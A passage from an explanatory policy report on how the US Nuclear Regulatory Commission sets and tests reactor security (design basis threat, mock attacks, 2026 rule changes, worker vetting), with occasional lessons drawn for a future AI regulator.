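The commissioners also reduced the weight of weapons and equipment that each attacker could carry. Three wanted more study of whether a heavier load would slow the attackers down.

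### Did the industry soften the threat?

GAO called the NRC's process "generally logical and well defined" but made two criticisms. The first was that the same analysts studied the intelligence while collecting the industry's objections. NRC officials said the staff changed the draft because of further analysis, citing reasons such as how rarely terrorists had used the weapons in question. GAO did not show that this was false, but it concluded that the process had created both the opportunity for the industry to influence the threat assessment and the appearance that it had.

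Danielle Brian of the watchdog group POGO, a critic of the industry, testified to a House subcommittee on national security that the GAO report was evidence of "inappropriate influence". That is stronger than what GAO found, but the suspicion is understandable because the vehicle bomb ended up at exactly the size the industry had suggested.

GAO's second criticism was that the commissioners had never set out criteria for deciding what was reasonable for private guards, though it accepted that they could make that decision. The commissioners reasoned differently about the two weapons they removed. Police or other authorities had found one in caches in the United States, and the other was easy to get and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. One commissioner thought such weapons were typical of an enemy of the United States, which owners don't have to defend against. Another accepted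 that attackers had become more likely to use them but wanted the staff to study whether private guards could reasonably defend against them. A third would have kept both and told GAO that the defense against one of them was affordable. The document summarizing the decision gave no reason for it.

In a letter to GAO, the NRC (2006) rejected "any implication of arbitrariness". It argued that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners' judgment, and that their recorded votes explained the decision well enough. It admitted departing from its usual practice by consulting the industry during the analysis, but said it did so to strengthen security quickly after September 11. It had since gone back to finishing a proposal before asking for comments.

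The NRC acted on the first criticism. According to GAO's later record of its recommendations, the threat analysts would now give senior managers an initial assessment before collecting outside comments, and a different branch would evaluate those comments first. The NRC did not change its position on the second criticism, and in the 2007 rule it again argued that detailed criteria would limit its judgment too much.

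The missing criteria make it hard to check whether the NRC obeys the rule against considering cost when it sets adequate protection. The agency insisted in 2007 that cost had not affected the level of protection it chose. But the commissioners had received a summary of the industry's cost estimates in 2003, and at least one considered affordability, though as a reason to demand more protection. The NRC also said that cost might affect the protected guidance when it compared ways to implement particular requirements. Outsiders can't see that guidance, so they can't tell whether cost affected only implementation or also the definition of the threat.

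A comparison with the Department of Energy suggests how much depends on policy. The department used similar intelligence to write its own design basis threat for sabotage at its nuclear sites, but GAO found the NRC's requirements generally less rigorous. The department also listed weapons that the NRC didn't, and adding them would have forced commercial plants to make substantial further changes. The gap doesn't prove that the NRC was too lenient, because the department's sites and private power plants are not in the same position.

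This problem would be worse for an AI regulator, because it would probably have to rely on the developers for much of what it knows about which defenses are feasible. It could reduce the risk by having one office assess the attackers and another hear from the companies, as the NRC eventually did.

### Why aircraft are not in the threat

Of the attacks the rule left out, attack by aircraft drew the most protest. About 820 of the 919 comments on the proposed rule supported "beamhenge" or a similar barrier. The campaign group Committee to Bridge the Gap had proposed beamhenge, which would surround key buildings with a frame of steel beams and cables to break up an incoming jet.

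The NRC replied that stopping an aircraft takes military weapons, such as ground-based missiles. A company would have very little time to identify a hostile plane and get permission to fire, and it might kill people nearby. The agency therefore left prevention to the armed forces and the aviation authorities, which had introduced reinforced cockpit doors, more air marshals and better screening since 2001.

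Owners did have to plan for limiting the damage. An order of February 2002 required them to work out how to keep the reactor core, the containment building and the spent fuel pool cool after an explosion or fire had destroyed a large part of the plant. Inspectors found big differences between plants, so the NRC issued more guidance and then, in June 2006, further orders. It also studied a few plants in detail and concluded that an airliner hitting a plant was unlikely to both damage the core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health.

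Public Citizen, Mothers for Peace and the state of New York asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to overturn the rule. They argued that a standard based on what private guards could reasonably do was new and did not adequately protect the public, and that the NRC had covertly considered cost. They also pointed out that Congress had specifically told the agency to consider threats from the air.

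The challengers lost in 2009. Judge Hall, writing for the majority, found that the standard was consistent with the NRC's earlier decisions, although the agency had never stated it explicitly. The majority reasoned that guards can fight attackers who arrive by truck, but a plane is more like a missile and leaves nobody to fight after the impact. The NRC was required only to consider air threats, and it had discussed them at length. It could also rely on other agencies to deal with a risk without ignoring that risk itself, especially when it was working with those agencies. The majority found no evidence in the record that the NRC had based its decision on cost.

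The petitioners' best argument was probably that the NRC had made owners put up passive barriers against truck bombs in 1994 and could do the same for planes. Hall answered that the NRC had ordered the truck barriers as an extra precaution and had never found them necessary for adequate protection. Since the NRC had decided that plants were adequately protected against aircraft, it did not have to require more.

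Judge Sidney Thomas agreed with the majority about the standard and about the NRC's right to withhold Safeguards Information, but he dissented on aircraft. Studies in the public record, some of which the NRC had commissioned, found that a crash could cause serious damage. One concluded that even a light aircraft hitting the control building could lead to a meltdown. The NRC didn't mention these studies in its rule. It relied on its own secret studies, which it never offered to let the judges read in private. Thomas also thought it made no sense to treat a truck bomb as a threat but not an airliner.

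The majority mentioned the worrying studies in its account of the background but didn't explain why the agency could leave them unanswered. Its ruling is best read as a decision about deference. The court asked whether the NRC's conclusion was implausible or contrary to law, and it didn't decide for itself whether a reactor would survive a crash. (In 2009 the NRC began to require designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a large airliner, while still treating such a crash as outside the design basis threat.)

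### Enemies of the United States

An older rule, section 50.13 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), also limits what owners have to do. It excuses an applicant for a reactor license from providing "design features or other measures" specifically to protect against attack or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person".

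The rule came out of a dispute over a utility's plan to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident who argued his own case, feared that Cuba might bomb them in the following decades. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, refused to let him raise the subject at the licensing hearing and then wrote its policy into section 50.13.

The commission reasoned that nobody could predict what an enemy would do over the life of a plant, or design a civilian reactor to withstand every modern weapon. It said that defending the country was traditionally the military's job, and that all citizens shared the burden. It also said that much of the relevant information was secret, and that discussing the rest in a public hearing would be unwise. Reactors, it added, were no different in this respect from other structures vital to the economy.

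The D.C. Circuit upheld both the rule and the permits in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968). Judge McGowan found nothing in the Atomic Energy Act that ordered the commission to consider enemy attack. He thought Congress expected an applicant to prove that its plant was secure against the applicant's "own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", not against whatever a foreign enemy could launch years later. The commission had in effect decided that requiring protection against enemy attack would stifle the civilian industry, and McGowan thought this decision fitted the act's purposes, which included creating that industry.

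The *Siegel* ruling permitted the commission to leave out enemy attacks but didn't forbid it to require some protection against them. The NRC has since made defense against sabotage part of adequate protection, and Congress has ordered it to revise the threat that owners must be able to defeat. Hall therefore noted in 2009 that the very broad discretion recognized in *Siegel* to ignore such risks "would not apply today".

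Section 50.13 doesn't define an "enemy", and the words "or other person" could easily cover a terrorist group. The industry has used this wording to resist tougher requirements. In 1994 it argued that the rule excused owners from defending against truck bombs. The NRC disagreed, because a company can build a vehicle barrier but can't stop a missile. The industry made a similar argument about weapons in 2003, and at least one commissioner adopted it. The commissioners then asked their lawyers to explain which features would identify an attack as the work of an enemy. The lawyers wrote an analysis, but GAO learned that it was never a paper for the commissioners to approve.

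The NRC tried to settle the matter in 2007 by explaining that the design basis threat depends on what attackers can do, not on their identity, nationality or sponsor. On this reading, an owner had to be able to stop a small team with rifles and explosives even if a foreign government had sent the team.

In June 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained why it wanted to let people view Safeguards Information on networked computers, citing "the design basis threat's focus on threats posed by non-state actors". Section 73.1 contains no such limit, and the remark was about information handling, so it doesn't by itself excuse owners from anything. It fits how the analysts built the threat, by studying terrorists and removing the weapons of foreign armies. But the agency used it to justify relaxing a restriction on computers, where the most capable intruder might well be a foreign intelligence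 service. A rule for AI developers with the same focus would leave out state-backed thieves, whom they have most reason to fear.

### Where the owner's job ends

Several commenters on the proposed threat rule wanted the NRC to draw a clear line between the owner's duties and the government's. They argued that federal forces should protect the plants against attacks that private guards couldn't reasonably stop. The industry also wanted a clear limit, with the national defense system responsible for everything beyond the design basis threat.

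The NRC declined to draw a line between the owner's responsibility and the government's. It expects guards to respond to an attack of any size, and to lose effectiveness only gradually if it exceeds what they can handle. It also wants owners, police and federal agencies to plan together, so that none of them fails to act because it thinks another is responsible. In practice, the fence is a rough boundary. GAO reported that the Department of Homeland Security concentrated on security "outside the fence" and relied on the NRC to regulate security inside it.

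The agency opposed replacing private guards with federal ones. It argued that a plant would then have two sets of employees, under different commands, responsible for the reactor's safety during an attack. It had reached much the same conclusion in a 1976 report to Congress.

The threat that private guards can reasonably be expected to defeat can change with the law. Guards generally had only the weapons that civilians could buy, and the NRC thought it would be unreasonable to require them to defeat a threat if doing so took weapons they weren't allowed to have. In 2005 Congress let the NRC authorize heavier weapons, and the NRC acknowledged that better means of response could justify a more severe threat in future without conflicting with section 50.13.

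If an attack is larger than the one an owner must be able to defeat, the public depends on forces the NRC doesn't control. The agency can make an owner hire more guards, but it has no power to federalize them or to send soldiers to a plant. In 2007 it noted that Congress had not required either.

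## What defenses must a plant have, and how are they tested?

Section 73.55 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, sets out the defenses a reactor owner needs to defeat the design basis threat. The online eCFR text in force in July 2026 requires a plant to be able to "detect, assess, interdict, and neutralize" attackers at all times. Its guards must notice intruders, work out what is happening, intercept them and stop them before they badly damage the reactor core or sabotage the spent fuel.

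The NRC has staged mock attacks at power plants since 1991 to check that guards can defend them, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). In April 2026 the agency decided to leave the mock attacks to the owners after 2028. In June it proposed dropping many of the detailed requirements in section 73.55.

### Barriers and alarms

The defenses start in the outer area that the owner controls. Barriers must stop a truck bomb far enough away that the blast can't destroy what the plant needs to keep its fuel safe. If a railroad line runs into the protected area, the owner must fit a derailer, remove a section of track or restrict access to the sidings. At any vehicle checkpoint in this outer area, at least two guards search the cab, engine compartment, underside and cargo. One must be armed and positioned to watch the search.

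The protected area has its own barrier, with a clear strip alongside it called the isolation zone. Sensors there must detect intruders while they are still trying to get through the barrier. Cameras record what happened before and after each alarm, so guards can tell an attacker from a stray animal. Guards search everybody who enters, except law enforcement officers on official duty. The guard who makes the final decision to admit people works in a bullet-resistant booth, which gives him or her a chance to call for help.

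Anyone must pass at least two barriers to reach vital equipment. The control room, the spent fuel pool and the central alarm station always count as vital areas, and any unoccupied vital area must be locked and alarmed.

Alarms sound in two separate stations, each with an operator on duty around the clock. Neither operator can turn off a sensor or disable the lock on a controlled door without the other's knowledge and agreement, which makes it hard for one corrupt operator to let attackers in. If there is a credible threat to the site, the owner must also apply a two-person rule in vital areas, so nobody is alone with the equipment.

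### Target sets

Guards can't protect every pipe and cable equally, so the owner has to identify the plant's target sets. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* defines a target set as the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause significant core damage, or drain the spent fuel pool and expose the fuel.

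Suppose either of two pumps can keep a reactor cool, and each pump has its own power supply. To stop the cooling, attackers must disable both pumps, both supplies, or one pump and the other pump's supply. That makes four target sets of two items each. Guards who protect one pump and its supply save at least one item in every set, so they prevent a meltdown even if the attackers destroy everything else.

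Real plants have many more combinations, and the owner must account for those too, including the ones that involve equipment outside the protected area. The owner must also consider cyberattacks, because a hacker who disabled one pump would leave the attackers on the ground with only one more to reach. Whenever the owner changes the equipment, it must check whether the target sets have changed.

### Delay and armed response

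Doors, fences and walls slow determined attackers down while the guards respond, but can't stop them permanently. The owner's plan specifies how quickly armed guards must act. Suppose attackers would need eight minutes after the first alarm to disable a whole target set, and guards would need five minutes to reach their positions and stop them. The plant would have three minutes to spare. If a weak door let the attackers finish three minutes sooner, the owner could fit a stronger door, move the guards closer or detect intruders earlier.

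Section 73.55 requires an owner to keep at least ten armed responders inside the protected area at all times, and more if the owner's plan needs them. These responders may not have other duties that could interfere with their response. Other armed security officers can reinforce them. Guards may use deadly force when they reasonably believe it is necessary to defend themselves or others, or when state or federal law otherwise allows it. They must notify the police of an attack, and where practicable the owner keeps agreements with local police that include how long help would take to arrive.

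An owner can choose where to put its responders but can't have only nine of them, even if nine would be enough.

### The cyber rule

A separate rule covers a plant's computers. The eCFR's *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, section 73.54, applies to systems that serve safety, security or emergency preparedness, including offsite communications. It also covers support systems whose compromise would harm any of those functions. The company's billing software would normally be exempt.

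The owner must protect these systems against attacks that would corrupt or expose data, block access or disrupt equipment. It first works out which systems need protection, then writes a plan for detecting an attack, limiting the damage, fixing the weakness and restoring service. The NRC approves the plan, but the owner keeps the detailed procedures, which inspectors can read.

In 2014 the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to narrow the rule to digital equipment that could directly cause core damage or spent fuel sabotage. The NRC refused in *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks* (2021). The broader scope makes sense given how target sets work, since a hacker could help an attack by silencing alarms without tampering with the reactor itself.

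Inspectors find the most problems in cybersecurity. It accounted for 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025, from 26 inspections. The NRC expects the number to fall as owners' programs mature.

Owners must also notify the agency of certain cyber events under a dedicated reporting rule, section 73.77. By June 2026, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, no licensee had filed such a notice. Licensees had instead reported incidents through the general channels for safety and security events. The agency now wants to abolish the separate notices. An AI regulator that wanted a count of attempted thefts would need a reporting rule that didn't overlap with others in this way.

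### How the NRC stages a mock attack

Each plant has a force-on-force inspection every three years, compared with every eight years before September 11, 2001, according to a 2026 NRC background paper.

Inspectors spend the first week touring the site, studying the owner's strategy and playing through attacks on a model of the plant. They then write a scenario aimed at possible weaknesses, with advice from US Special Operations Command. The mock attackers turn the scenario into a detailed mission plan. Once the inspectors approve the plan, they give it to the owner, who needs it to prepare the referees and any simulations. The owner can object that part of the scenario is unrealistic or exceeds the design basis threat.

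The attack takes place after a two-week gap, which will increase to three weeks in 2027 because of outside feedback. The attackers try to reach a target set and simulate destroying it. Both sides use laser equipment and weapons that fire blanks. The plant's normal guard force stays on duty throughout, and a second group of guards fights the mock attackers.

The NRC has used four categories for inspection results. The table gives the 2025 count for each from the agency's report to Congress, which covers 17 inspections at power plants and one at a fuel plant.

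| Result | Meaning | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out the approved strategy and protected the target set | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers disabled part of the target set before the guards stopped them | 1 |
| Ineffective | The attackers disabled the whole target set | 2 |
| Indeterminate | A problem with the exercise made the result unreliable | 0 |

Bad weather and a lapse in government funding caused the cancellation of three more exercises.

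After a failed exercise, the owner puts temporary measures in place where necessary and works on a lasting correction. The NRC also treats the failure as an inspection finding, which it grades by color from green, for very low significance, through white and yellow to red. Anything above green brings extra regulatory action. All the failed exercises from 2018 to 2025 led to green findings, a mild grade given that the attackers did enough simulated damage to cause a probable meltdown.

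### What the exercises have found

Plants did much worse in the 1990s. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that by 1998 the agency had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating. At 27 of them, or 47 percent, the guards failed to stop mock attackers from causing a simulated meltdown. Edwin Lyman is director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists and has campaigned for stronger reactor security since before 2001.

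There were eight failures from 2018 to 2025, never more than two in a year. If the two failures in 2025 were at different plants, 12 percent of the power plants inspected that year failed. Lyman estimates that 5 to 10 percent still fail each year, but he agrees that performance has improved significantly since the 1990s. The improvement may be greater than the figures suggest, because the NRC made the design basis threat more severe in 2003. But the agency has also changed how it runs the exercises, so the rates from the two periods aren't strictly comparable.

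The exercises still turn up problems that other inspections miss. The NRC says they reveal weaknesses "not readily observable through security plans", even at plants that have been through several. For instance, inspectors have noticed that guards needed to move differently and identify targets better to avoid shooting one another.

Ordinary inspection results need more caution. Security findings at power plants and fuel plants fell by 48 percent in 2025, to a total of 64, while inspections fell by only 10 percent. The NRC attributes the drop in findings to both fewer problems in areas such as cybersecurity and access control and its own move to more selective inspection. In June 2025 it told inspectors to check only the minimum number of samples unless an owner performed badly, so some of the drop probably comes from less checking.

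### Advance notice and conflicts of interest

Guards at a plant get weeks of warning before a mock attack, which they wouldn't get before a real one, and can prepare in ways they couldn't keep up all year. Lyman says owners strengthened their security before the tests of the 1990s, which makes the 47 percent failure rate look worse.

Mock attacks are hard to run without some advance notice. The plant keeps running during the exercise, so the owner has to bring in a second guard force, train referees and make sure nobody mistakes a mock attacker for a real one. A successful exercise shows that guards can win when they expect an attack, but it is weaker evidence that they would win on an ordinary night.

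Critics also object that the industry organizes the teams that play the attackers. The Nuclear Energy Institute manages one of the two teams that the NRC uses, and Entergy and NextEra, which own reactors, manage the other. Since 2019 owners have also been able to set up their own teams with NRC approval. In the 1990s the NRC supplied the attackers itself.

The NRC replies that it has three protections against a conflict of interest:

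- Its inspectors and the military advisers supervise the attackers and check that they are properly prepared.
- It provides standard laser equipment, through an agreement with the Department of Energy, so neither side depends on the owner's gear.
- It writes the scenarios, with little involvement by the owner.

The attackers do win sometimes, so they are not simply letting the guards succeed. Nobody knows how often a fully independent team would win.

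### Handing the exercises to owners

None of those protections applies when an owner runs its own annual exercise and the NRC only watches. In April 2026, the commissioners chose this arrangement for the future.

The NRC had already been running fewer exercises itself. It ran three per inspection until 2014, when it cut the number to two and began observing an exercise run by the owner. From January 2026 it ran only one. In July 2025 the Nuclear Energy Institute had asked it to stop running them altogether.

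The NRC's staff wanted the agency to keep running exercises itself. King (2026), in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, proposed two NRC exercises in a single visit, with owners allowed to draft the scenarios for approval. Michael King, the NRC's top staff official, argued that one exercise might end quickly or test only a narrow line of attack. The commissioners rejected the proposal. Safford (2026), in *Staff Requirements*, recorded their decision to keep one NRC exercise and one observed exercise per plant until the current three-year cycle ends in 2028. After that, the NRC will observe a single exercise run by the owner.

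Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News that the agency would never give up all control and would still pick the target. He said owners know their plants best, so their involvement would make the scenarios more realistic. In UCS's *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman compared the new arrangement to professional wrestling. He expects a "stage-managed event" that violates Congress's instruction to deal with conflicts of interest.

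Groom is right that an owner knows its plant's weak points, but the owner also has an obvious reason to avoid testing them. The NRC has not yet explained how it will prevent this. Its staff must present a plan for the change by June 2028.

Section 170D requires the NRC to "conduct" the evaluations and to reduce conflicts of interest as it considers "necessary and appropriate". It is legally unsettled whether watching an exercise and judging the result is enough. The agency can argue that this counts as conducting an evaluation, but a challenger could answer that Congress wanted an independent test. NRC lawyers did not object to the staff's proposal, but under that proposal the agency would still have approved every scenario.

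The commissioners also approved dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective" from the NRC's descriptions of exercise results. Under the staff's plan, a failed exercise will no longer count as a finding in itself. King argued that time-outs and simulations can distort an exercise, and that the labels encouraged owners to argue over scenarios instead of learning from mistakes. Owners would still have to correct weaknesses, but the annual report to Congress would no longer contain formal outcomes, so the yearly count of failures would end just as owners take over the exercises.

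Two further changes will make the exercises easier for the guards. The staff plans to limit how many features of the design basis threat attackers can use in one exercise, based on a scoring system that the industry is developing. It will also stop acting out some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as crawling through narrow openings, and cover them in other inspections instead.

Routine inspections are shrinking too. The staff proposed replacing eight of the 11 inspection procedures with two new ones, which would cut average inspection time per plant from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170. Cybersecurity inspections will happen every three years instead of every two. King acknowledged that problems the owners miss could then go undiscovered for longer, at a time when plants are installing more digital equipment. Inspectors based at the plants will take over some of the security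 specialists' work. King thought they would need only a little training, but Lyman says they are already overwhelmed.

The NRC defends its inspection changes in *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) by arguing that inspectors should focus on how well a plant performs instead of checking a list of separate requirements. The commissioners told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance declines significantly. A decline will be harder to see with fewer inspection hours and no failure count.

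### The June 2026 proposal

The rules are also changing. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 called for a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations. The proposed security rule, published on June 26, 2026, is part of the response. The table shows some of the main changes it would make to physical security.

| Subject | Existing rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of protection | "High assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" |
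| Armed responders | At least ten | As many as the owner's strategy needs |
| Police and other outside responders | Support the plant's own guards | Could replace some of the guards, or all of them with the NRC's prior approval |
| Tactical drills | Four a year | Two a year |
| Each guard's part in a full exercise | Every year | Every three years |
| On-the-job training | 40 hours | As many hours as the owner considers necessary |
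| Review of the security program | Every two years | At intervals that depend on risk |

Owners would still run at least one full exercise a year. Plants that comply with the existing rule wouldn't have to change anything, and most of the new options would be voluntary.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission offers the greatest relief to reactors with no "achievable" target set. A target set is achievable if attackers within the design basis threat could destroy it, nobody could then fix the damage in time, and the resulting release would exceed the dose limits in the agency's licensing rules.

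The owner of a small reactor would be exempt from the rest of section 73.55 if the reactor held so little fuel, and cooled itself so reliably, that no such attack could cause a release above those limits, even without any help from guards or operators. The owner could run the plant without armed responders but would still have to follow the rules on cybersecurity, access authorization and Safeguards Information that apply to it. An owner that relied on an operator to open a valve, or on guards to delay the attackers, would have to ensure those measures worked in an attack. An owner with an achievable target set would need a full security program.

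This is a sensible way to scale security to the danger. It rewards companies for designing reactors that are hard to sabotage, which is cheaper than adding guards later. But it also relies heavily on the owner's analysis, and a mistake there could leave a dangerous plant without guards.

The proposal tightens one requirement, the protection of uranium enriched well beyond the level in ordinary reactor fuel. Some new reactors will use this uranium, and the agency has concluded that its 1979 rules for protecting it have gaps. Lyman, who opposes most of the proposal, welcomes this part.

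### Savings and costs

The agency expects savings of between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, including its own small share. The lower figure uses a 7 percent discount rate, which gives less weight to later savings, and the higher figure uses 3 percent. The savings come to between $45.2 million and $51.8 million a year, or roughly half a million dollars for each of the 94 commercial reactors, including the savings from vetting and drug testing.

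These figures measure a change in spending, not a plant's total security costs. The ten-responder minimum gives some idea of the scale. Keeping ten posts filled around the clock takes 87,600 hours of work a year. At 2,000 hours per person, that is about 44 full-time guards, so removing one post would save more than four salaries. This estimate doesn't allow for vacations, sickness or training, and a plant also needs people to staff its gates, patrols and alarm stations.

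This cost would be a much greater burden for a small reactor than for a large one, because a small reactor needs the same ten responders but sells less electricity. The industry plans to build many small reactors, so it has a strong reason to want the minimum removed.

### The arguments over the proposal

In a statement published with the proposal, NRC chairman Ho Nieh argues that the old rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past" (NRC, 2026). Lighting is a good example. The existing rule sets a minimum brightness at ground level, though it also lets owners use low-light technology. Modern sensors can spot an intruder in the dark better than a person can under a lamp, so there is little reason to keep a brightness figure in the rule. The agency also says guards at existing plants have shown that they keep their skills, so they need fewer compulsory drills.

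That second argument is weaker, because the drills may be the reason the guards perform well. It doesn't work at all for a company that has never run a plant, yet the proposed cuts would apply to new licensees too. The agency asked the public whether it should limit the cuts to companies with a good record.

In UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Lyman says the aim is "simply to save reactor owners money". One of his two specific objections is that local police have other priorities, might arrive late, and lack the training and resources to fight modern terrorists. He is right about the timing for an ordinary large plant, which would fail to meet the rule unless its barriers could hold attackers until the police came. The agency expects most of its new alternatives to suit other types of reactor. It would have to approve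 any plan that relied entirely on outside responders, but how strict it would be is unknown.

Lyman's other objection is to a change in what guards must prevent. The existing rule requires owners to prevent significant core damage, while the proposed rule requires them to prevent a radioactive release above the dose limits. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, part of the core melted but little radiation escaped. Lyman says guards could let attackers cause an even worse accident without violating the proposed rule.

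The agency proposed the change because some new reactors have no conventional core to damage. It says existing plants would meet the new goal by continuing to prevent core damage. But the proposal lets current owners adopt the new goal voluntarily, and an owner that did so might be able to rely on the containment building to hold in radiation after a meltdown. The agency could have kept the core damage standard for existing reactors and written a separate one for new designs.

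A more general problem is that the NRC is relaxing its instructions and its tests at the same time. A performance-based rule lets owners find cheaper ways to get the same result, so somebody has to check the result. The agency says it will use inspections to verify changes that existing owners make under the new rule, but it is cutting those inspections by almost half and handing the mock attacks to the owners. Replacing the ten-responder minimum could be an improvement if a demanding, independent test took its place, but relying on the owner's own analysis and an exercise the owner runs is much riskier.

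The comment period closed on July 27, 2026, after a public meeting that month. The rule was apparently not yet final in late October. On October 28, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported that a rule on reusing government test data was the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the executive order.

### Industry and political pressure

According to Lyman, the NRC ended the mock attacks in the summer of 1998 under pressure from the industry, which was embarrassed by the poor results of the 1990s. David Orrik, a former Navy SEAL who led the tests, filed an internal dissent that several colleagues supported. After senior managers rejected it, the dissenters went to the press, and the NRC had to bring the tests back.

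The industry then suggested that plants run their own exercises while the NRC observed. Orrik called this "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". Lyman says the agency was about to adopt the idea when the attacks of September 11, 2001, made it politically impossible. Congress wrote the three-year evaluations into law in 2005. Twenty-one years later, the commissioners adopted a plan very close to the industry's original proposal.

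President Trump's order explains only part of this. The cuts to NRC-run exercises began in 2014, and in May 2024, before he returned to office, the commissioners approved the reduction to a single exercise. Congress also told the agency to make its oversight more efficient in the ADVANCE Act, which passed that year with support from both parties. But the order evidently made a difference. As recently as 2018 the commissioners told their staff not to abolish the exercises, and in 2026 they went further than their staff advised.

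The pressure to cut security costs is persistent because owners pay for guards every day, while the benefit is an attack that never happens or never succeeds. A long period without attacks can make the guards seem unnecessary. An AI regulator would probably face the same pressure from frontier developers, especially after a test that made one of them look careless.

How easily the NRC can relax a requirement depends on where it is written. Its commissioners could vote to transfer the mock attacks to owners, because the agency's own inspection program specified who runs them. The ten-responder minimum is in a regulation, so the NRC can remove it only through a public rulemaking. It can't abolish the three-year evaluations, because section 170D requires them.

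## How are nuclear workers vetted and kept fit for duty?

The design basis threat includes help from insiders, and mock attacks reveal little about electricians, programmers and other workers who already have badges. Owners therefore run two programs for employees and contractors. They use the access authorization program to decide who can enter protected areas without an escort, and the fitness for duty program to deal with drugs, alcohol and fatigue.

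The vetting rule, *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* (title 10, section 73.56 of the Code of Federal Regulations), requires "high assurance" that the people it covers are "trustworthy and reliable", so that they don't pose an unreasonable risk to the public or to national security, including the risk of radiological sabotage. The rule doesn't list disqualifying crimes or debts. A company employee called the reviewing official weighs the evidence and decides whether to grant access, while the NRC writes the rules and inspects the program.

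The rule also requires the same vetting for people who work next to the reactor and for anyone whose job would let them harm the plant's safety, security or emergency preparedness by electronic means, even from off site.

### From application to badge

Suppose an electrician applies for a few weeks' contract work while a plant is shut down for refueling. The company can't start checking her background until she signs a consent form. She can withdraw her consent, but that ends her application, and other plants can see that she withdrew. The company can turn her down for refusing to provide her history, for lying about it, or for hiding an earlier denial at another plant.

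The company first confirms that a worker is who she claims to be. It checks that her Social Security number is hers and, if she is a foreign national, that she has the immigration status she claims. It also uses her fingerprints to check her identity.

The company then checks the applicant's last three years of work. For the most recent year, it must ask every employer, however short the job. For the two years before that, it need only ask the employer she worked for longest in each calendar month. It must also find out what she did while unemployed. If an employer doesn't respond within three business days, the company must record this and confirm the job through another source.

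The company reviews her full credit history, including any sign that she has misused a Social Security number. It asks people who know her whether she has a reputation for being trustworthy and reliable, but it can't use close relatives or anybody she lives with as references. Section 149 of the Atomic Energy Act requires an FBI fingerprint check, which provides her criminal record. The reviewing official must consider all of that record. Owners also send information about the people they vet to the FBI's Threat Screening Center, which manages the federal terrorist watchlist.

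The electrician also takes a standardized psychological test. A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist decides in advance which scores call for an interview. Applicants for the most critical jobs, such as reactor operator and armed guard, get an interview regardless of their scores.

The reviewing official can reject an applicant as soon as disqualifying information turns up but can't approve her until all the checks are complete. The information is valid for only 30 days, so a slow check may force the company to repeat earlier ones. The applicant must also pass a drug and alcohol test and an exam on recognizing suspicious behavior.

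An electrician's badge won't open every door. The plant keeps a list of people who can enter each vital area alone, and a manager or supervisor must reapprove it at least every 31 days. Once the electrician finishes her work in the pump room, she should come off that room's list, even though she remains trustworthy.

Contract workers often move from plant to plant, so companies can rely on one another's checks. A worker who left her last plant on good terms within the last 30 days needs only the consent, history and identity steps. After more than a year away she needs a new psychological assessment, and after three years she must repeat the full initial process. A worker who was denied access at one plant can't enter the protected area of another, even with an escort, until she completes the full initial process there.

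The people who run the checks need vetting too. A dishonest screener could approve an accomplice, or sell the personal information in the files.

### Watching people after they are hired

Once the electrician has a badge, she and her colleagues must report worrying behavior by one another. The reviewing official must reassess anyone who is reported and suspend or end that person's access if there is reason to doubt their trustworthiness. Workers take refresher training every year.

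She must also promptly report her own arrests, criminal charges and most other serious legal trouble, but not speeding tickets. The reviewing official has to reconsider her access on the day the report arrives.

Self-reporting depends on workers' honesty, so the company repeats some of its checks, more often for people in critical jobs. These include people who run the plant's computer networks, grant access to others or know the defense plan in detail. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed several changes to these checks.

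| Check | Most workers | Critical jobs | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal history | Every 5 years | Every 3 years | Less often at plants that sign up for continuous government alerts |
| Credit history | Every 5 years | Every 3 years | No repeat checks |
| Psychological assessment | Not repeated | Every 5 years | Same interval |
| Supervisor's review | Every year | Every year | Only if the supervisor sees too little of the worker to form an opinion |

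The alerts could come from an FBI service called Rap Back, which keeps a worker's fingerprints on file and notifies the subscriber of new criminal activity. Under the existing rule, if a worker hides an arrest, the company might not learn of it for almost five years. With Rap Back, it could learn soon after the arrest. Joining is optional, though, and an owner that doesn't join would keep the existing schedule.

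The case for ending repeat credit checks is weaker. The agency says they add little, and that criminal checks and observation by colleagues find problems more effectively. That may be true of sabotage, but people who sell secrets often do it for money, and serious debt can appear on a credit report without any arrest or odd behavior at work. An AI developer worried about bribery would have more reason than a reactor owner to keep this check.

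The switch to "reasonable assurance" would also apply to vetting. Owners would audit their own programs every three years instead of every two, and their off-site vetting contractors every two years instead of every year. Staff at small reactors that qualified for the exemption from most physical security rules would not need psychological assessments. They could receive minimal guidance on reporting suspicious behavior, like that of the "If you see something, say something" campaign.

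### When the company says no

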